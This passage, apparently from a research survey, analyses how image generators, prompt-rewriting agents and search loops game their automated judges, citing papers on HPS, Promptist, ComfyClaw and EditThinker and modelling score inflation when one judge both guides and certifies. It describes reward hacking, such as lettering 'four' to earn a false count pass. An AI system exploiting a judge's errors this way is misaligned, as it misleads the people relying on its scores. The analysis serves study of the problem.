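The scorer's own paper, *HPSv3* (2025), is more favourable. It compares ImageReward, PickScore, HPS v2 and HPSv3 as rewards in otherwise identical reinforcement learning runs, and reports that all four improved the images and that HPSv3 reduced reward hacking. The claim may hold for ordinary prompts in that setting. But Ma and colleagues got oversaturated colours when they trained a generator through HPSv3's gradient, and Guo and colleagues' examples show that HPSv3 can favour the wrong image when a prompt asks for an unusual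 look.

### Artifacts under four rewards

Hong and colleagues compared the effects of different rewards on one generator, Janus-Pro. The first run used HPS, which represents human preference. The second used Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects appear. The third used ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and the fourth combined HPS with Grounding DINO. The researchers tracked each run with eight existing scorers.

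Training with each reward mainly raised that reward's own score and those of similar scorers. Training with HPS raised the preference and aesthetic scores but lowered the composition and prompt-match scores, and its scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training with the detector or ORM raised that reward's own score but lowered the preference, aesthetic and image-quality scores. PickScore, VQAScore and a general scorer called UnifiedReward did not rise consistently in any run.

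HPS led to vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, while the detector and ORM led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism. A plain background presumably makes objects easier to detect, so even a reward that isn't meant to measure aesthetics can favour a style. The combined reward gave steadier and more moderate gains, but HPS still dominated it and the colours stayed oversaturated.

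All four runs produced artifacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues show example images and report that the score from their own artifact detector did not improve meaningfully in any run. This is good evidence that the rewards did not remove artifacts, but weaker evidence that they caused them, since Janus-Pro probably made deformed objects before the training too.

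To test whether scorers detect such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each pair made for the same prompt. People judged one image in each pair to be free of artifacts. The accuracy column counts a tie as half correct.

| Scorer | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
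| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS did little better than chance at choosing the clean image over the flawed one, and the LAION predictor favoured the flawed image more than half the time. The detector and ORM gave most pairs equal scores, but when they scored two images differently, they favoured the clean one about three quarters of the time. A warped racket still counts as a racket under these rewards, so they give a generator no reason to straighten it.

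### How ArtifactReward works

ArtifactReward, the best scorer in the table, is the remedy that Hong and colleagues propose. It uses an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and leaves its weights unchanged. The model answers whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and the reward is

R = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no)).

Training changes only the wording of the question, using about 200 example images with and without artifacts. Hong and colleagues started from a single rough question. In each round, the procedure collects images that the model classified wrongly, generates criticisms of the current wording and writes new versions in response. It then scores every version by

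LL = y · log p(yes) + (1 − y) · log(1 − p(yes)),

where y is 1 for an image with artifacts and 0 for a clean one, and carries the best versions into the next round. One of the resulting prompts names irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors as things to look for, and it tells the model to disregard deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements. That exception matters, because an artifact detector could otherwise become another scorer that favours realism.

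The 80% accuracy may overstate how well ArtifactReward works, since its wording was tuned on the same kind of fault as the test pairs. The more important test is whether it improves training. Hong and colleagues added it to each reward and had GPT-4o grade the resulting images on the benchmark WISE. The table shows grades without and with ArtifactReward for the one-billion-parameter Janus-Pro. T2I-R1 is an existing method that combines several rewards.

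| Training reward | Match to prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| HPS | 0.296 → 0.300 | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.612 → 0.547 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 → 0.315 | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.440 → 0.507 |
| ORM | 0.321 → 0.334 | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.506 → 0.510 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.319 → 0.334 | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.596 → 0.521 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.337 → 0.344 | 0.495 → 0.558 | 0.568 → 0.520 |

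ArtifactReward clearly raised realism in every comparison and slightly improved the match to the prompt. It lowered the aesthetic grade wherever HPS was among the rewards. Hong and colleagues attribute this drop to the loss of exaggerated colour.

By GPT-4o's grades in the same table, every reward improved the small model on all three measures, even without ArtifactReward, so the artifacts from reward hacking accompanied a general improvement. The seven-billion-parameter version was better to begin with, and training it on HPS alone lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and the match to the prompt from 0.434 to 0.416, while raising the aesthetic grade from 0.553 to 0.653. A flawed reward may help a weak generator more than it harms it, but a stronger generator has less to gain.

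Gains were smaller on another benchmark, LMM4LMM, where two fine-tuned models graded the images. For the larger generator trained with HPS and Grounding DINO, ArtifactReward left the total nearly unchanged, at 1.015 against 1.016. Models graded the final images on every benchmark, and ArtifactReward is itself a vision-language judge, so some of the measured gain could come from errors it shares with the graders. A blind comparison by people would settle whether the images look more natural.

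### When a scorer marks down detail

Ba and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which a scorer gives a rich, attractive picture too low a score. A short prompt never mentions everything in a detailed image, and they argue that similarity scores penalise what it leaves out. They split the information in an image v into the part it shares with the text t and the rest:

I(v) = I(v; t) + I(v | t)

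They then approximate the CLIP score as

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t) · I(v)).

Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information and two images both express all of it. A plain image with 5 further units scores 4/√(4 × 9) = 0.67, while a detailed image with 12 further units scores 4/√(4 × 16) = 0.50. The formula is only a rough analogy for what CLIP computes, but it explains why a loop guided by similarity might remove atmosphere and background detail.

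To train a scorer without this flaw, Ba and colleagues took 360,000 prompts from the dataset behind PickScore. For each one they had an image that a user had rejected, I₁, and one that the user had preferred, I₂. They had a language model write a richer version of the prompt and generated a new image from it, I₃. The ICT score, for "image-contained text", measures how fully an image expresses the prompt. Its training labels for the original prompt are

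E₃ = 1, E₂ = min(CLIP(I₂)/θ, 1), E₁ = min(CLIP(I₁)/θ, E₂).

Once the CLIP similarity reaches the threshold θ, the label stays at 1, so extra detail can no longer lower it. A companion model, HP, receives only the image and learns to rank I₃ above I₂ and I₂ above I₁.

The labels assume that I₃, the image made from the rewritten prompt, is always the best, so a richly lit picture of three apples gets a full mark for "four red apples on a table" if it came from that prompt. This assumption also explains most of the reported accuracy.

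| Scorer | I₂ above I₁ (users' choices) | I₃ above I₂ (assumed) | I₃ above I₁ (assumed) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% | 63.8% | 60.3% |
| HPS v2 | 67.0% | 71.6% | 80.0% | 72.9% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% | 86.9% | 79.0% |
| ICT and HP combined | 66.4% | 100% | 100% | 88.8% |

The combined model beats PickScore by almost 10 points on average, but it does worse on the only column of actual human choices. Its perfect results may mean that it learned to recognise images from the newer generators. PickScore and HPS v2 also ranked the rewritten image first in more than 70% of cases, so the problem is much clearer for CLIP than for models trained on preferences. Some of the low scores may be correct, since a rewritten prompt can add things the user did not want.

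Using the scorers as rewards to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo gives better evidence. The original generator scored 0.69 on GenEval, a test of objects, counts, colours and positions. Training on CLIP alone cut the score to 0.13, while PickScore lowered it to 0.66 and ICT raised it to 0.71. Ten annotators then compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred images from the generator trained with HP to the original generator's 70.9% of the time, and images from the one trained with ICT alone 56.2% of the time.

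HP never receives the prompt, so it probably won mainly because of how its images look. Ba and colleagues describe intricate backgrounds as one of its strengths. People may well like these backgrounds when the prompt is open, but a loop that rewards detail on every prompt can add too much of it, just as HPS leads to too much colour.

### When a new style is an improvement

If a score is meant to measure how well an image matches the prompt, a generator that raises it by making images glossier is gaming it. The gain is real, though, if the score is meant to measure what people like and they prefer glossier images. Guo and colleagues accept that a generator may follow general taste when the user leaves the style open, but they object when users ask for a different style and still get the popular one.

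Human comparisons can distinguish better style from a gamed matching score if they assess content and style separately. Researchers could take images from before and after training, check their content with a count or a checklist, and compare only pairs that satisfy the prompt equally well. Raters who don't know which image is which would then say which one matches the request better and, separately, which one they would rather use. If they see no difference in the match but prefer the new image, the style has improved and any rise in a matching score is gaming. Ba and colleagues' annotators considered prompt expression and visual appeal together, so their 70.9% figure can't be separated into content and style.

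Asking raters separate questions does not remove every bias, since Mannering and colleagues' raters favoured attractive faces even when judging fidelity. Comparisons of portraits should also use similarly attractive faces. The raters should not come from the group whose votes trained the judge. Some prompts should ask for dark, plain or ugly pictures, because a generator that has really improved will follow those prompts too.

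The comparison should also include images from several points in training, because people may like a little more colour but not a lot more. The shift stops being useful when human preference levels off while the score keeps rising, as happened in Ban and colleagues' run with a preference reward alone. Finally, raters need to see whole sets of images as well as pairs. A softly lit portrait with a blurred background may win every comparison, but raters would notice that the generator now makes little else only if they saw its images for twenty different prompts together.

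## How prompt-rewriting agents and search find a judge's errors

A loop can game a judge without training the image generator, by trying different starting noise, prompts or workflows and keeping the ones that score highest. A search of this kind produced the clock with "4:45" written on its face.

### Searching through starting noise

With a deterministic sampler, a diffusion model's starting noise and prompt together determine the finished picture, so a loop can choose between pictures by choosing between starting noises. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how much a generator improves when a loop spends more computing power on choosing the noise. They call the judge a verifier. This is a different group from the one behind *FAIL*.

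Ma and colleagues began with SiT-XL, a generator that takes one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of a written prompt. The loop tried many noise samples and kept the picture that CLIP, or the vision model DINO, matched most strongly to the requested class. This raised the Inception Score, which is high when a separate classifier confidently recognises the objects, but the pictures became much less varied. They named this effect verifier hacking, after reward hacking.

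The judge scores one picture at a time, so its scores don't measure variety. If a loop makes 50 pictures of apples and always keeps the most typical candidate, it may end up with 50 centred apples on plain backgrounds, each of which still matches its class. The experiment therefore shows a loss of variety rather than high scores for wrong pictures.

The loss depended on the search method. Best-of-n, which Ma and colleagues call random search, draws from all possible noises and quickly converges on the images the judge scores highest. Zero-order search starts with one noise, tries a few neighbours at a fixed distance, moves to the best of them and repeats. Each search stays fairly close to its starting point, so separate searches end in different pictures. Zero-order search kept more variety, and the Inception Score still rose.

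### When one judge's score rises and another's falls

Ma and colleagues then used written prompts from the DrawBench benchmark. For each of its 200 prompts, they generated 96 images with FLUX.1-dev and kept the one a judge scored highest. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025) used the same prompts and judges with Infinity-2B, a generator that builds an image in 13 stages from coarse to fine. The paper's beam search keeps the best few partial images at each stage, tries several continuations of each and scores the completed versions with the judge. The table shows the paper's largest search, which scored 390 images per prompt.

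| Judge that guided the search | FLUX: aesthetic score | FLUX: CLIPScore | FLUX: ImageReward | Infinity: aesthetic score | Infinity: CLIPScore | Infinity: ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 7.75 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| CLIP | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 5.86 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 6.16 | 0.73 | 1.68 |

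On both generators, searching with the aesthetic predictor lowered the CLIPScore, and searching with CLIP lowered the aesthetic score. Searching with ImageReward lowered neither.

A lower CLIPScore is weak evidence that a picture matches its prompt less well, because CLIP also responds to differences that don't matter. Riise and colleagues have better evidence from T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark that uses other models to check colours, textures, positions and similar details. When the aesthetic predictor chose the best of 195 images, the texture score fell from 0.61 to 0.58 and the position score from 0.26 to 0.23. For the prompt "a metallic ring and a fluffy hat", the predictor picked an attractive image with no ring from 390 candidates. The predictor never receives the prompt, so it could not penalize the image for lacking a ring.

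This is gaming if the aesthetic score is meant to measure overall image quality, although the damage was small. Ma and colleagues point out that search only selects from images the frozen generator can already make, whereas fine-tuning on the same scores can make a model collapse into a single high-scoring style. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash grade the FLUX images from 0 to 100, and the average grade rose from 84.29 to 86.04 when the aesthetic predictor guided the search and to 86.15 when CLIP did.

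That grade is the average of five aspects, one of which is accuracy to the prompt. If accuracy fell by 5 points and the other four aspects rose by 3.5 points each, the average would still rise by 1.8. The grades therefore show that the images did not get worse overall, but the images may still have followed their prompts less closely than before.

In a separate test by Ma and colleagues on T2I-CompBench, the CLIP-guided search did improve the match between images and prompts. It raised FLUX's score in all six categories, though CLIP's errors limited the gain. The score for counts rose from 0.617 to 0.646 with CLIP and to 0.679 with ImageReward.

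### How a stronger search changes the result

Riise and colleagues generated 500 images for each DrawBench prompt and measured how the best score grows with the number of candidates, k. For all three judges, it followed

average best score ≈ α log k + β,

where α and β are constants for each judge. Every doubling of the number of images therefore adds about the same amount to the score. In their experiments with random search, going from 54 to 390 images raised the aesthetic score from 6.92 to 7.19, or about 0.1 per doubling. Beam search reached 7.75 with 390 images. If the logarithmic trend continued, random search would need more than 20,000 images per prompt to get there.

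Beam search can therefore reach scores that best-of-n would rarely find. CLIPScore was 0.67 with both methods, so the higher score did not bring more damage in this case.

More varied candidates can also give a judge more chances to make mistakes. When Riise and colleagues made Infinity's output more random and searched with ImageReward, the score for counts rose from 0.62 to 0.64, but the position score fell from 0.30 to 0.29. They suggest that the extra candidates included wrong layouts that ImageReward did not penalise. This is plausible, but a drop of 0.01 is too small to confirm it.

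They report the least verifier hacking for ImageReward and LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model fine-tuned to check images against prompts. In the best-of-195 test, ImageReward scored slightly higher on colours (0.84 against 0.82), and LLaVA-OneVision scored clearly higher on positions (0.36 against 0.27). The benchmark checks colours with a version of BLIP, and ImageReward is also built on BLIP, so shared errors could explain its small lead. LLaVA-OneVision's lead is more convincing because an object detector checks the positions.

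### Promptist's reward

A loop can also search through wordings of the prompt. Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, built an early system of this kind, Promptist. It uses the small language model GPT-2 to rewrite the user's prompt and Stable Diffusion 1.4 to draw the result. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 on prompts that people had written for the image gallery Lexica, paired with plainer versions of the same requests. Then they used reinforcement learning, with the reward

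R = f_aes + f_rel − η log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

Here x is the user's prompt and y the rewritten one. The aesthetic term, f_aes, is the aesthetic score of the image made from y minus that of the image made from x. The last term penalises rewrites that the trained model π produces much more readily than the fine-tuned model π₀ did, and η sets the strength of this penalty. The relevance term is

f_rel = min(20 × CLIP − 5.6, 0),

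where CLIP is the plain cosine between the new image and the user's prompt.

The relevance term, 20 × cosine − 5.6, reaches its maximum of 0 at a cosine of 0.28. A rewrite that moves the cosine between 0.28 and 0.32, in either direction, doesn't change this term, so once the image is relevant enough, further reward has to come almost entirely from the aesthetic term. Below 0.28, each drop of 0.01 lowers the reward by 0.2 points. At 0.26 the penalty is 0.4, so any aesthetic gain above 0.4 more than offsets it.

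Hao and colleagues report the two scores separately for prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts:

| Prompt given to the generator | Aesthetic score | CLIP cosine with the user's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| User's own prompt | 5.47 | 0.28 |
| Prompt engineered by a person | 5.87 | 0.26 |
| Rewrite after fine-tuning only | 6.15 | 0.25 |
| Rewrite after reinforcement learning | 6.26 | 0.26 |

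Promptist gained 0.79 aesthetic points and received a relevance penalty of about 0.4. The penalty is approximate because rounding the cosine to two decimals can change it by 0.1.

The rewrites mostly keep the user's words and add style terms. For "A rabbit is wearing a space suit", the additions include "digital Art", the name of the illustrator Greg Rutkowski and a reference to ArtStation, a portfolio site for digital artists. For "The roof is wet from the rain", they include "intricate", "elegant", "digital painting", "concept art" and several similar terms. Someone who wanted a photograph of a wet roof would get a painting, and the rewrite would receive only a small penalty if the roof was still recognisable.

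The reward favours such words because they can raise the aesthetic predictor's score for almost any picture. The penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model does little to discourage them, since that model had already learned them from Lexica.

That also makes it hard to attribute them to the judge. Fine-tuning on human prompts produced 0.68 of the 0.79-point aesthetic gain before the reward was used. Reinforcement learning added only 0.11 and slightly raised the CLIP cosine. It made a larger difference on plain photo captions, where it increased the gain in total reward from 0.28 to 0.48, but Hao and colleagues do not report separate aesthetic and relevance scores for those captions.

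They did notice that very long rewrites occasionally gave "aesthetically pleasing but misleading results", which looks like gaming, especially when the user's prompt was short. They therefore limited each rewrite during training to a random maximum of 15 to 75 tokens (words or parts of words). They do not say how often the problem occurred or how well the limit worked.

Three annotators generally preferred images from the rewritten prompts to images from the original ones. The published comparison covers which images were more pleasing, so it provides little evidence about whether they still showed what the user had asked for. Promptist improves looks while lowering CLIP cosine similarity, its measure of relevance, and this creates the conditions for gaming. But its main results do not establish that the images lost requested content, because added detail can also lower similarity scores.

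### Scoring the image against a rewritten prompt

Promptist always compares the image with the user's own prompt. Some systems compare it with the rewritten prompt, which moves the target. With G(y) as the image that the generator makes from the rewritten prompt y, the two scores are

fidelity to the user: s(G(y), x)

fidelity to the rewrite: s(G(y), y).

A rewriter can raise the second score by asking for something easier. If it changes "four red apples on a table" to "red apples on a table", a picture of three red apples on a table matches the rewritten prompt, and even a judge that counts without error would accept it. The rewriter can also add "soft light" and "oil painting", which the user didn't request, and the score may rise because the picture has both.

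The prompt optimiser VisualPrompter reports CLIP scores between its images and the optimised prompts. High scores mean that the generator follows the new prompts well, but they do not measure whether the images match the users' original prompts. This is a weakness in the measurement and does not by itself show gaming, since the images may match the original prompts too.

A judge that receives both prompts can still confuse them. EditThinker, a system for editing photographs, gives its judge the user's instruction and the latest rewrite. The judge's score should measure how well the edit follows the user's instruction, and the training scores do. But the written scoring rules refer only to "the text instruction", which could mean either one.

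### One ComfyClaw run, step by step

Newer agents can change much more than the prompt. ComfyUI is a program in which users build an image workflow from connected blocks, for example one that loads a generator and another that enlarges the result. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COMFYCLAW*, let a language model build and repair these workflows. A run proceeds as follows:

1. The agent builds a basic workflow and rewrites the user's prompt in more detail.
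2. ComfyUI runs the workflow and produces an image.
3. The judge, which is the same model as the agent, answers a list of yes/no checks based on the user's prompt. It also gives a detail score from 1 to 10, describes faults and suggests changes.
4. The system combines the checks and the detail score into a reward.
5. If the reward is too low and the agent has rounds left, it changes the workflow and tries again. Otherwise the system delivers the image from the round with the highest reward.

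The reward is

r = 0.6 × (checks passed / all checks) + 0.4 × (detail score / 10).

With ten checks, one pass is worth 0.6/10 = 0.06 and one detail point is worth 0.04, so a false pass adds as much as 1.5 detail points. With n checks, a pass is worth 15/n detail points, so a false pass matters most for short prompts. For the apple prompt, which has four checks (apples, red, on a table, four of them), a false pass is worth 3.75 detail points.

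Three invented results for the apple prompt show how the reward can choose the wrong image:

| Image | Checks passed | Detail score | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain picture of four apples | 4 of 4 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Glossy picture of three apples | 3 of 4 | 10 | 0.85 |
| Three apples and the word "four", which the judge counts as four apples | 4 of 4 | 7 | 0.88 |

The correct picture comes last. The glossy picture beats it because its detail score outweighs its failed check for the missing apple. The lettered picture wins because of a false pass.

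The judge's instructions make the glossy result less likely by reserving detail scores of 9 and 10 for images that are faithful to the prompt. With a detail score of 8, the glossy picture would get 0.77 and lose to the correct one. The rule does not help with the lettered picture. The judge answers the checks and gives the detail score in a single response, so if it mistakes the word "four" for four apples, the rule does not require a lower detail score.

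The agent can change more than the prompt. In runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Li and colleagues recorded 35,612 workflow changes. Of these, 39.3% changed the prompt's text, 35.8% adjusted the sampling settings, and 11.4% divided the image into regions with their own instructions. These changes can correct real faults. In one example, the agent separated parts of the image until all four lions were purple, and the reward rose from 0.33 to 0.91.

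ComfyClaw's own instructions also push images towards a particular look by having the agent add "quality boosters" such as "8k", "ultra detailed" and "award winning" in every round. The developers chose these words, so they are not evidence that the agent discovered a bias in the judge. The instructions also put "text" in the negative prompt, which lists things the generator should avoid. This may accidentally suppress the typographic shortcut, but it could also spoil a picture if the user wanted a sign in it.

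### Skills that carry a judge's errors forward

In ordinary best-of-n, a judge's mistake affects one image, but ComfyClaw can carry it over to later prompts even though the generator's weights never change. After a batch of prompts, the agent groups similar successes and failures and writes reusable instructions, called skills, that later runs can look up.

A run counts as a success if r is at least 0.9. With ten checks, an image that fails one of them but has a detail score of 9 gets 0.54 + 0.36 = 0.90 and just qualifies. To test a new skill, the agent writes three new prompts and compares the average reward with and without the skill. The system accepts the skill if the average does not fall:

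Δ = average r with the skill − average r without it ≥ 0.

The same judge supplies r in this test. A skill that told the agent to write the requested number on a sign would pass if the judge kept accepting the sign as evidence. Testing on new prompts can show that a skill works only for the original examples, but it cannot expose an error that the judge also makes on the new prompts. The test is also lenient, because a skill with no real effect will pass about half the time if the rewards vary only at random.

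Runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 318 skills, which accounted for 49.8% of the agent's skill lookups. The most popular have names such as "spatial-anchor-with-count", "attribute-binding" and "material-texture-detail", which suggest help with real requirements rather than tricks for fooling the judge.

The final results also suggest real improvement. Li and colleagues used a separate model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to grade the finished images. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent and Z-Image-Turbo as the generator, the score on the GenEval2 benchmark rose from 41.88 for a single run without feedback to 62.01 for the complete system. Two annotators also rated the images without knowing which method had made each one. Their average rating rose from 4.26 to 4.53 out of 5 for Z-Image-Turbo and from 3.65 to 4.49 for another generator, LongCat-Image.

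The annotators gave one rating for prompt match, beauty and technical quality together, so a more polished style could account for part of the rise. The automatic grades rose most with an agent from the Qwen family, to which the grader also belongs. The agent and the grader may share errors, or the agent may simply be better. Li and colleagues published the human ratings only for images made with Claude, which leaves both explanations possible.

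ComfyClaw has most of the conditions for gaming, including a judge that misses the same errors as the agent, a rule that keeps the highest score and a library that saves whatever worked. Li and colleagues did not measure false passes, so their results do not demonstrate gaming. The chance of a false pass over repeated attempts depends on how often the judge errs and whether it repeats its errors.

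### EditThinker and the value of more rounds

Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *EditThinker*, used a similar loop to edit existing images. One vision-language model with 8 billion parameters inspects the edited image, explains what is wrong, gives two scores from 0 to 10 and rewrites the instruction. A frozen editor then applies the new instruction to the original photograph, so damage from one round does not pass directly into the next. The loop stops after five rounds or when

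√(semantic score × quality score) ≥ 8.

The semantic score measures whether the edit follows the instruction and leaves everything else alone, and the quality score measures whether the result looks natural. Because the formula multiplies the scores, a high score for one can't hide a very low score for the other, as it can in ComfyClaw's sum. A high score can still partly compensate for a lower one, so an edit with a perfect quality score of 10 needs a semantic score of only 6.4 to stop the loop.

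Zheng and colleagues varied the maximum number of rounds with the editor FLUX.1 Kontext. They compared EditThinker with best-of-n, in which the reward model EditScore chose the edit. The scores come from the GEdit benchmark.

| Maximum rounds or candidates | EditThinker score | Average number of edits made | Best-of-n score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.18 | 1.00 | 6.18 |
| 2 | 6.93 | 1.67 | 6.41 |
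| 4 | 7.05 | 2.07 | 6.59 |
| 6 | 7.06 | 2.24 | 6.62 |
| 8 | 7.14 | 2.35 | 6.64 |
| 10 | 7.16 | 2.44 | 6.67 |

The second round added 0.75 points of the total 0.98-point gain, and the next eight added only 0.23. This is partly because the loop usually stopped early, so raising the limit from four to ten added fewer than 0.4 edits on average. But the gains from best-of-n, which always made the full number of edits, also levelled off. Once the easy faults are gone, extra rounds improve the image little but still give the judge new chances to accept a faulty one.

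The measured gain may depend partly on the judge. GPT-4.1 supplied the example critiques and the rewards that trained EditThinker, so Zheng and colleagues repeated the evaluation with Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of the GPT judges. Gemini's scores also rose, which supports a real improvement, but the gains were smaller than in the main results. They were 0.66 rather than 0.84 on GEdit, and 0.37 rather than 0.71 on ImgEdit, another benchmark. The size of the improvement is uncertain because Gemini may simply use the scales differently, or EditThinker may have learned some of GPT-4.1's preferences.

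More rounds can also make an edit worse without any gaming. In one case, the user wanted a beach instead of a lawn and an umbrella instead of a tree. Later rounds removed a phone booth that should have stayed. The judge's score correctly fell from 4.33 to 3.67, so the fault lay in the rewritten instructions or the editor. In a separate test of 16 rounds, the loop never produced the requested Chinese text.

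## What happens when the same judge guides and certifies

ComfyClaw stops as soon as its judge's reward is high enough, so the same model guides the work and determines when it is finished. Many other loops also use one judge for both. A loop keeps some images because the judge overrated them, and if the same judge then certifies the result, it will probably overrate them again.

### Random error, bias and miscalibration

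A judge's random error is the part of its error that changes when it scores the same image again. If a vision-language judge gives one picture of four apples a 7, then an 8, then a 7, the differences are random error. CLIP has practically none, because it returns the same number every time for the same image and text.

A systematic bias is an error that a judge repeats whenever it scores the same kind of image. If a judge reports four apples because the word "four" is written on the tabletop, it will usually make the same mistake on the next image that contains writing.

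A judge is miscalibrated when its scores differ systematically from the images' true quality or true chance of success. If a well-calibrated judge gives each of 100 images a 90% chance of matching the prompt, about 90 of them will match.

Calibration depends on the images as well as on the judge. Suppose the judge gives a score of 0.9 to 100 pictures from an untrained generator. Of these, 90 show the four apples requested in the prompt, and 10 show three apples and the word "four". Training then makes the pictures containing the word nine times as common and leaves the number of correct ones unchanged. Only half of the 180 pictures that score 0.9 now match the prompt, although the judge has not changed.

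### How choosing the best of 16 inflates the score

A simple model shows how selection alone can inflate a score. Let Q be an image's true quality, E the judge's error, and

S = Q + E

the score. Assume that Q and E are independent, that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the loop draws 16 independent images and keeps the one with the highest S.

The variances add up, so S has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The average maximum of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.77, which gives the chosen image an expected score of

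1.77 × 1.41 ≈ 2.50.

Quality and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of any given score:

E[Q | S = s] = s × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)) = s/2

The chosen image therefore has an expected quality of 1.25, and the other 1.25 points of its score are selection inflation. Before selection, the judge's scores were right on average, since the mean score and the mean quality were both 0. The inflation can occur even if the judge has no preference for gloss or lettering, because picking the highest score favours images the judge happened to overrate.

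Now let a second judge, which had no part in the selection, score the chosen image. Assume that its error also has a variance of 1, is independent of quality and has a correlation of c with the first judge's error. The first judge's average error on the chosen image is 1.25, so the second judge's is 1.25c, and it reports

1.25 + 1.25c.

| Correlation of the two judges' errors | Second judge's expected score | True expected quality |
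|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.88 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

The second judge gives the right answer only if its errors are unrelated to the first judge's. Two scorers that build on CLIP or were trained on the same votes probably share errors, which would put c above 0 and leave the second score still too high.

The formula also explains why a judge tends to rate the loop it guided above other loops. Suppose two loops each select the best of 16 images, one using judge A and the other using judge B. Both produce images with an expected quality of 1.25, but with c = 0.5, judge A gives its own loop 2.50 and the other loop 1.88. A paper that included only judge A's scores would therefore report a nonexistent improvement. FuseDream shows a similar pattern: its images scored higher than real photographs on CLIP, which guided the search, but not on a separate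 retrieval model.

If the model's assumptions held exactly, a developer using best-of-n with an unchanged generator could correct the certificate by halving every score. But training the generator or following the judge's gradient produces images with errors that random sampling would rarely find, and real errors are seldom normally distributed. The figures therefore illustrate how large the effect can be in best-of-n, but do not predict its size for a particular system.

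### Asking the same judge again

To see what a second opinion from the same judge can do, split its error into two parts:

E = R + B

R is the random part of the error, which changes each time the loop queries the judge, and B is the bias, which stays the same for a given image. Let each have a variance of 0.5. If the loop queries the judge k times per image and averages the answers, the variance of the error becomes 0.5 + 0.5/k. The table shows the expected results for the best of 16.

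| Askings per image | Score | True quality | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 1.37 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 2.20 | 1.42 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 2.16 | 1.44 | 0.72 |

Repetition leads to better choices, but more than half of the inflation remains however often the loop asks. With CLIP, repetition changes nothing.

Selecting on one score per image and then rescoring only the winner with the same judge takes less compute. The new score acts like one from a second judge whose c equals the share of the error variance that comes from bias, here 0.5. It averages 1.88, which is closer to the true quality than 2.50 but still too high.

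Agreement between a judge's repeated answers can be misleading. If the judge counts the word "four" in an image as evidence of four apples, ten identical answers show only that its random error is small.

### False passes over many attempts

Many loops need only a pass or a fail. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 5% of faulty images, independently from one attempt to the next, and the generator cannot draw what the prompt asks for. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one false pass is

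1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

The loop needs only one, because it stops there and delivers the image.

The result changes if the judge errs more on some prompts than on others. An average false-pass rate of 5% could also mean that the judge passes every faulty image for one prompt in twenty and none for the rest. Ten attempts then end in a false pass for only 5% of prompts. Asking the judge three times about each image and following the majority wouldn't remove these errors, because the judge would pass the same images each time. If the 5% were purely random error, the same vote would cut the rate to 0.7% per image and the chance of a false pass over ten attempts to about 7%.

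Most generators succeed some of the time, and the harm depends heavily on how often they do. The next table is based on a hypothetical judge that passes every correct image and 5% of faulty ones.

| Chance that an attempt is correct | Share of accepted images that are faulty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 1% | 83% |

A judge with the same error rate can therefore be reliable on easy prompts and nearly useless on hard ones.

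Rare shortcuts become likely in a similar way. If 1% of a generator's images contain a shortcut that the judge rewards, a batch of 100 contains at least one with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If 1% of a generator's images contain a shortcut, and the judge scores those images above all others, best-of-100 selection will pick one of them 63% of the time. A developer who inspects 30 random images from the same generator has a 74% chance of seeing none.

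### How critiques and stored lessons spread an error

A judge that writes critiques also influences which images the loop makes next. In *See it. Say it. Sorted*, Zhang, Liu and Li (2025) describe a system that turns a rough sketch and written instructions into a clean diagram. In each round, a vision-language model lists the differences between the sketch and the current diagram, several language models propose changes to the SVG code, and a vision-language judge selects the best candidate.

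If the diagram lacks an arrow and the critic misses the omission, the proposals are unlikely to restore it. Even if one does by chance, a judge that misses the same omissions as the critic may not prefer it. If the critic and judge each miss 20% of missing arrows and their errors are independent, both miss the same arrow 4% of the time. If they are the same model and always make the same errors, both miss it 20% of the time.

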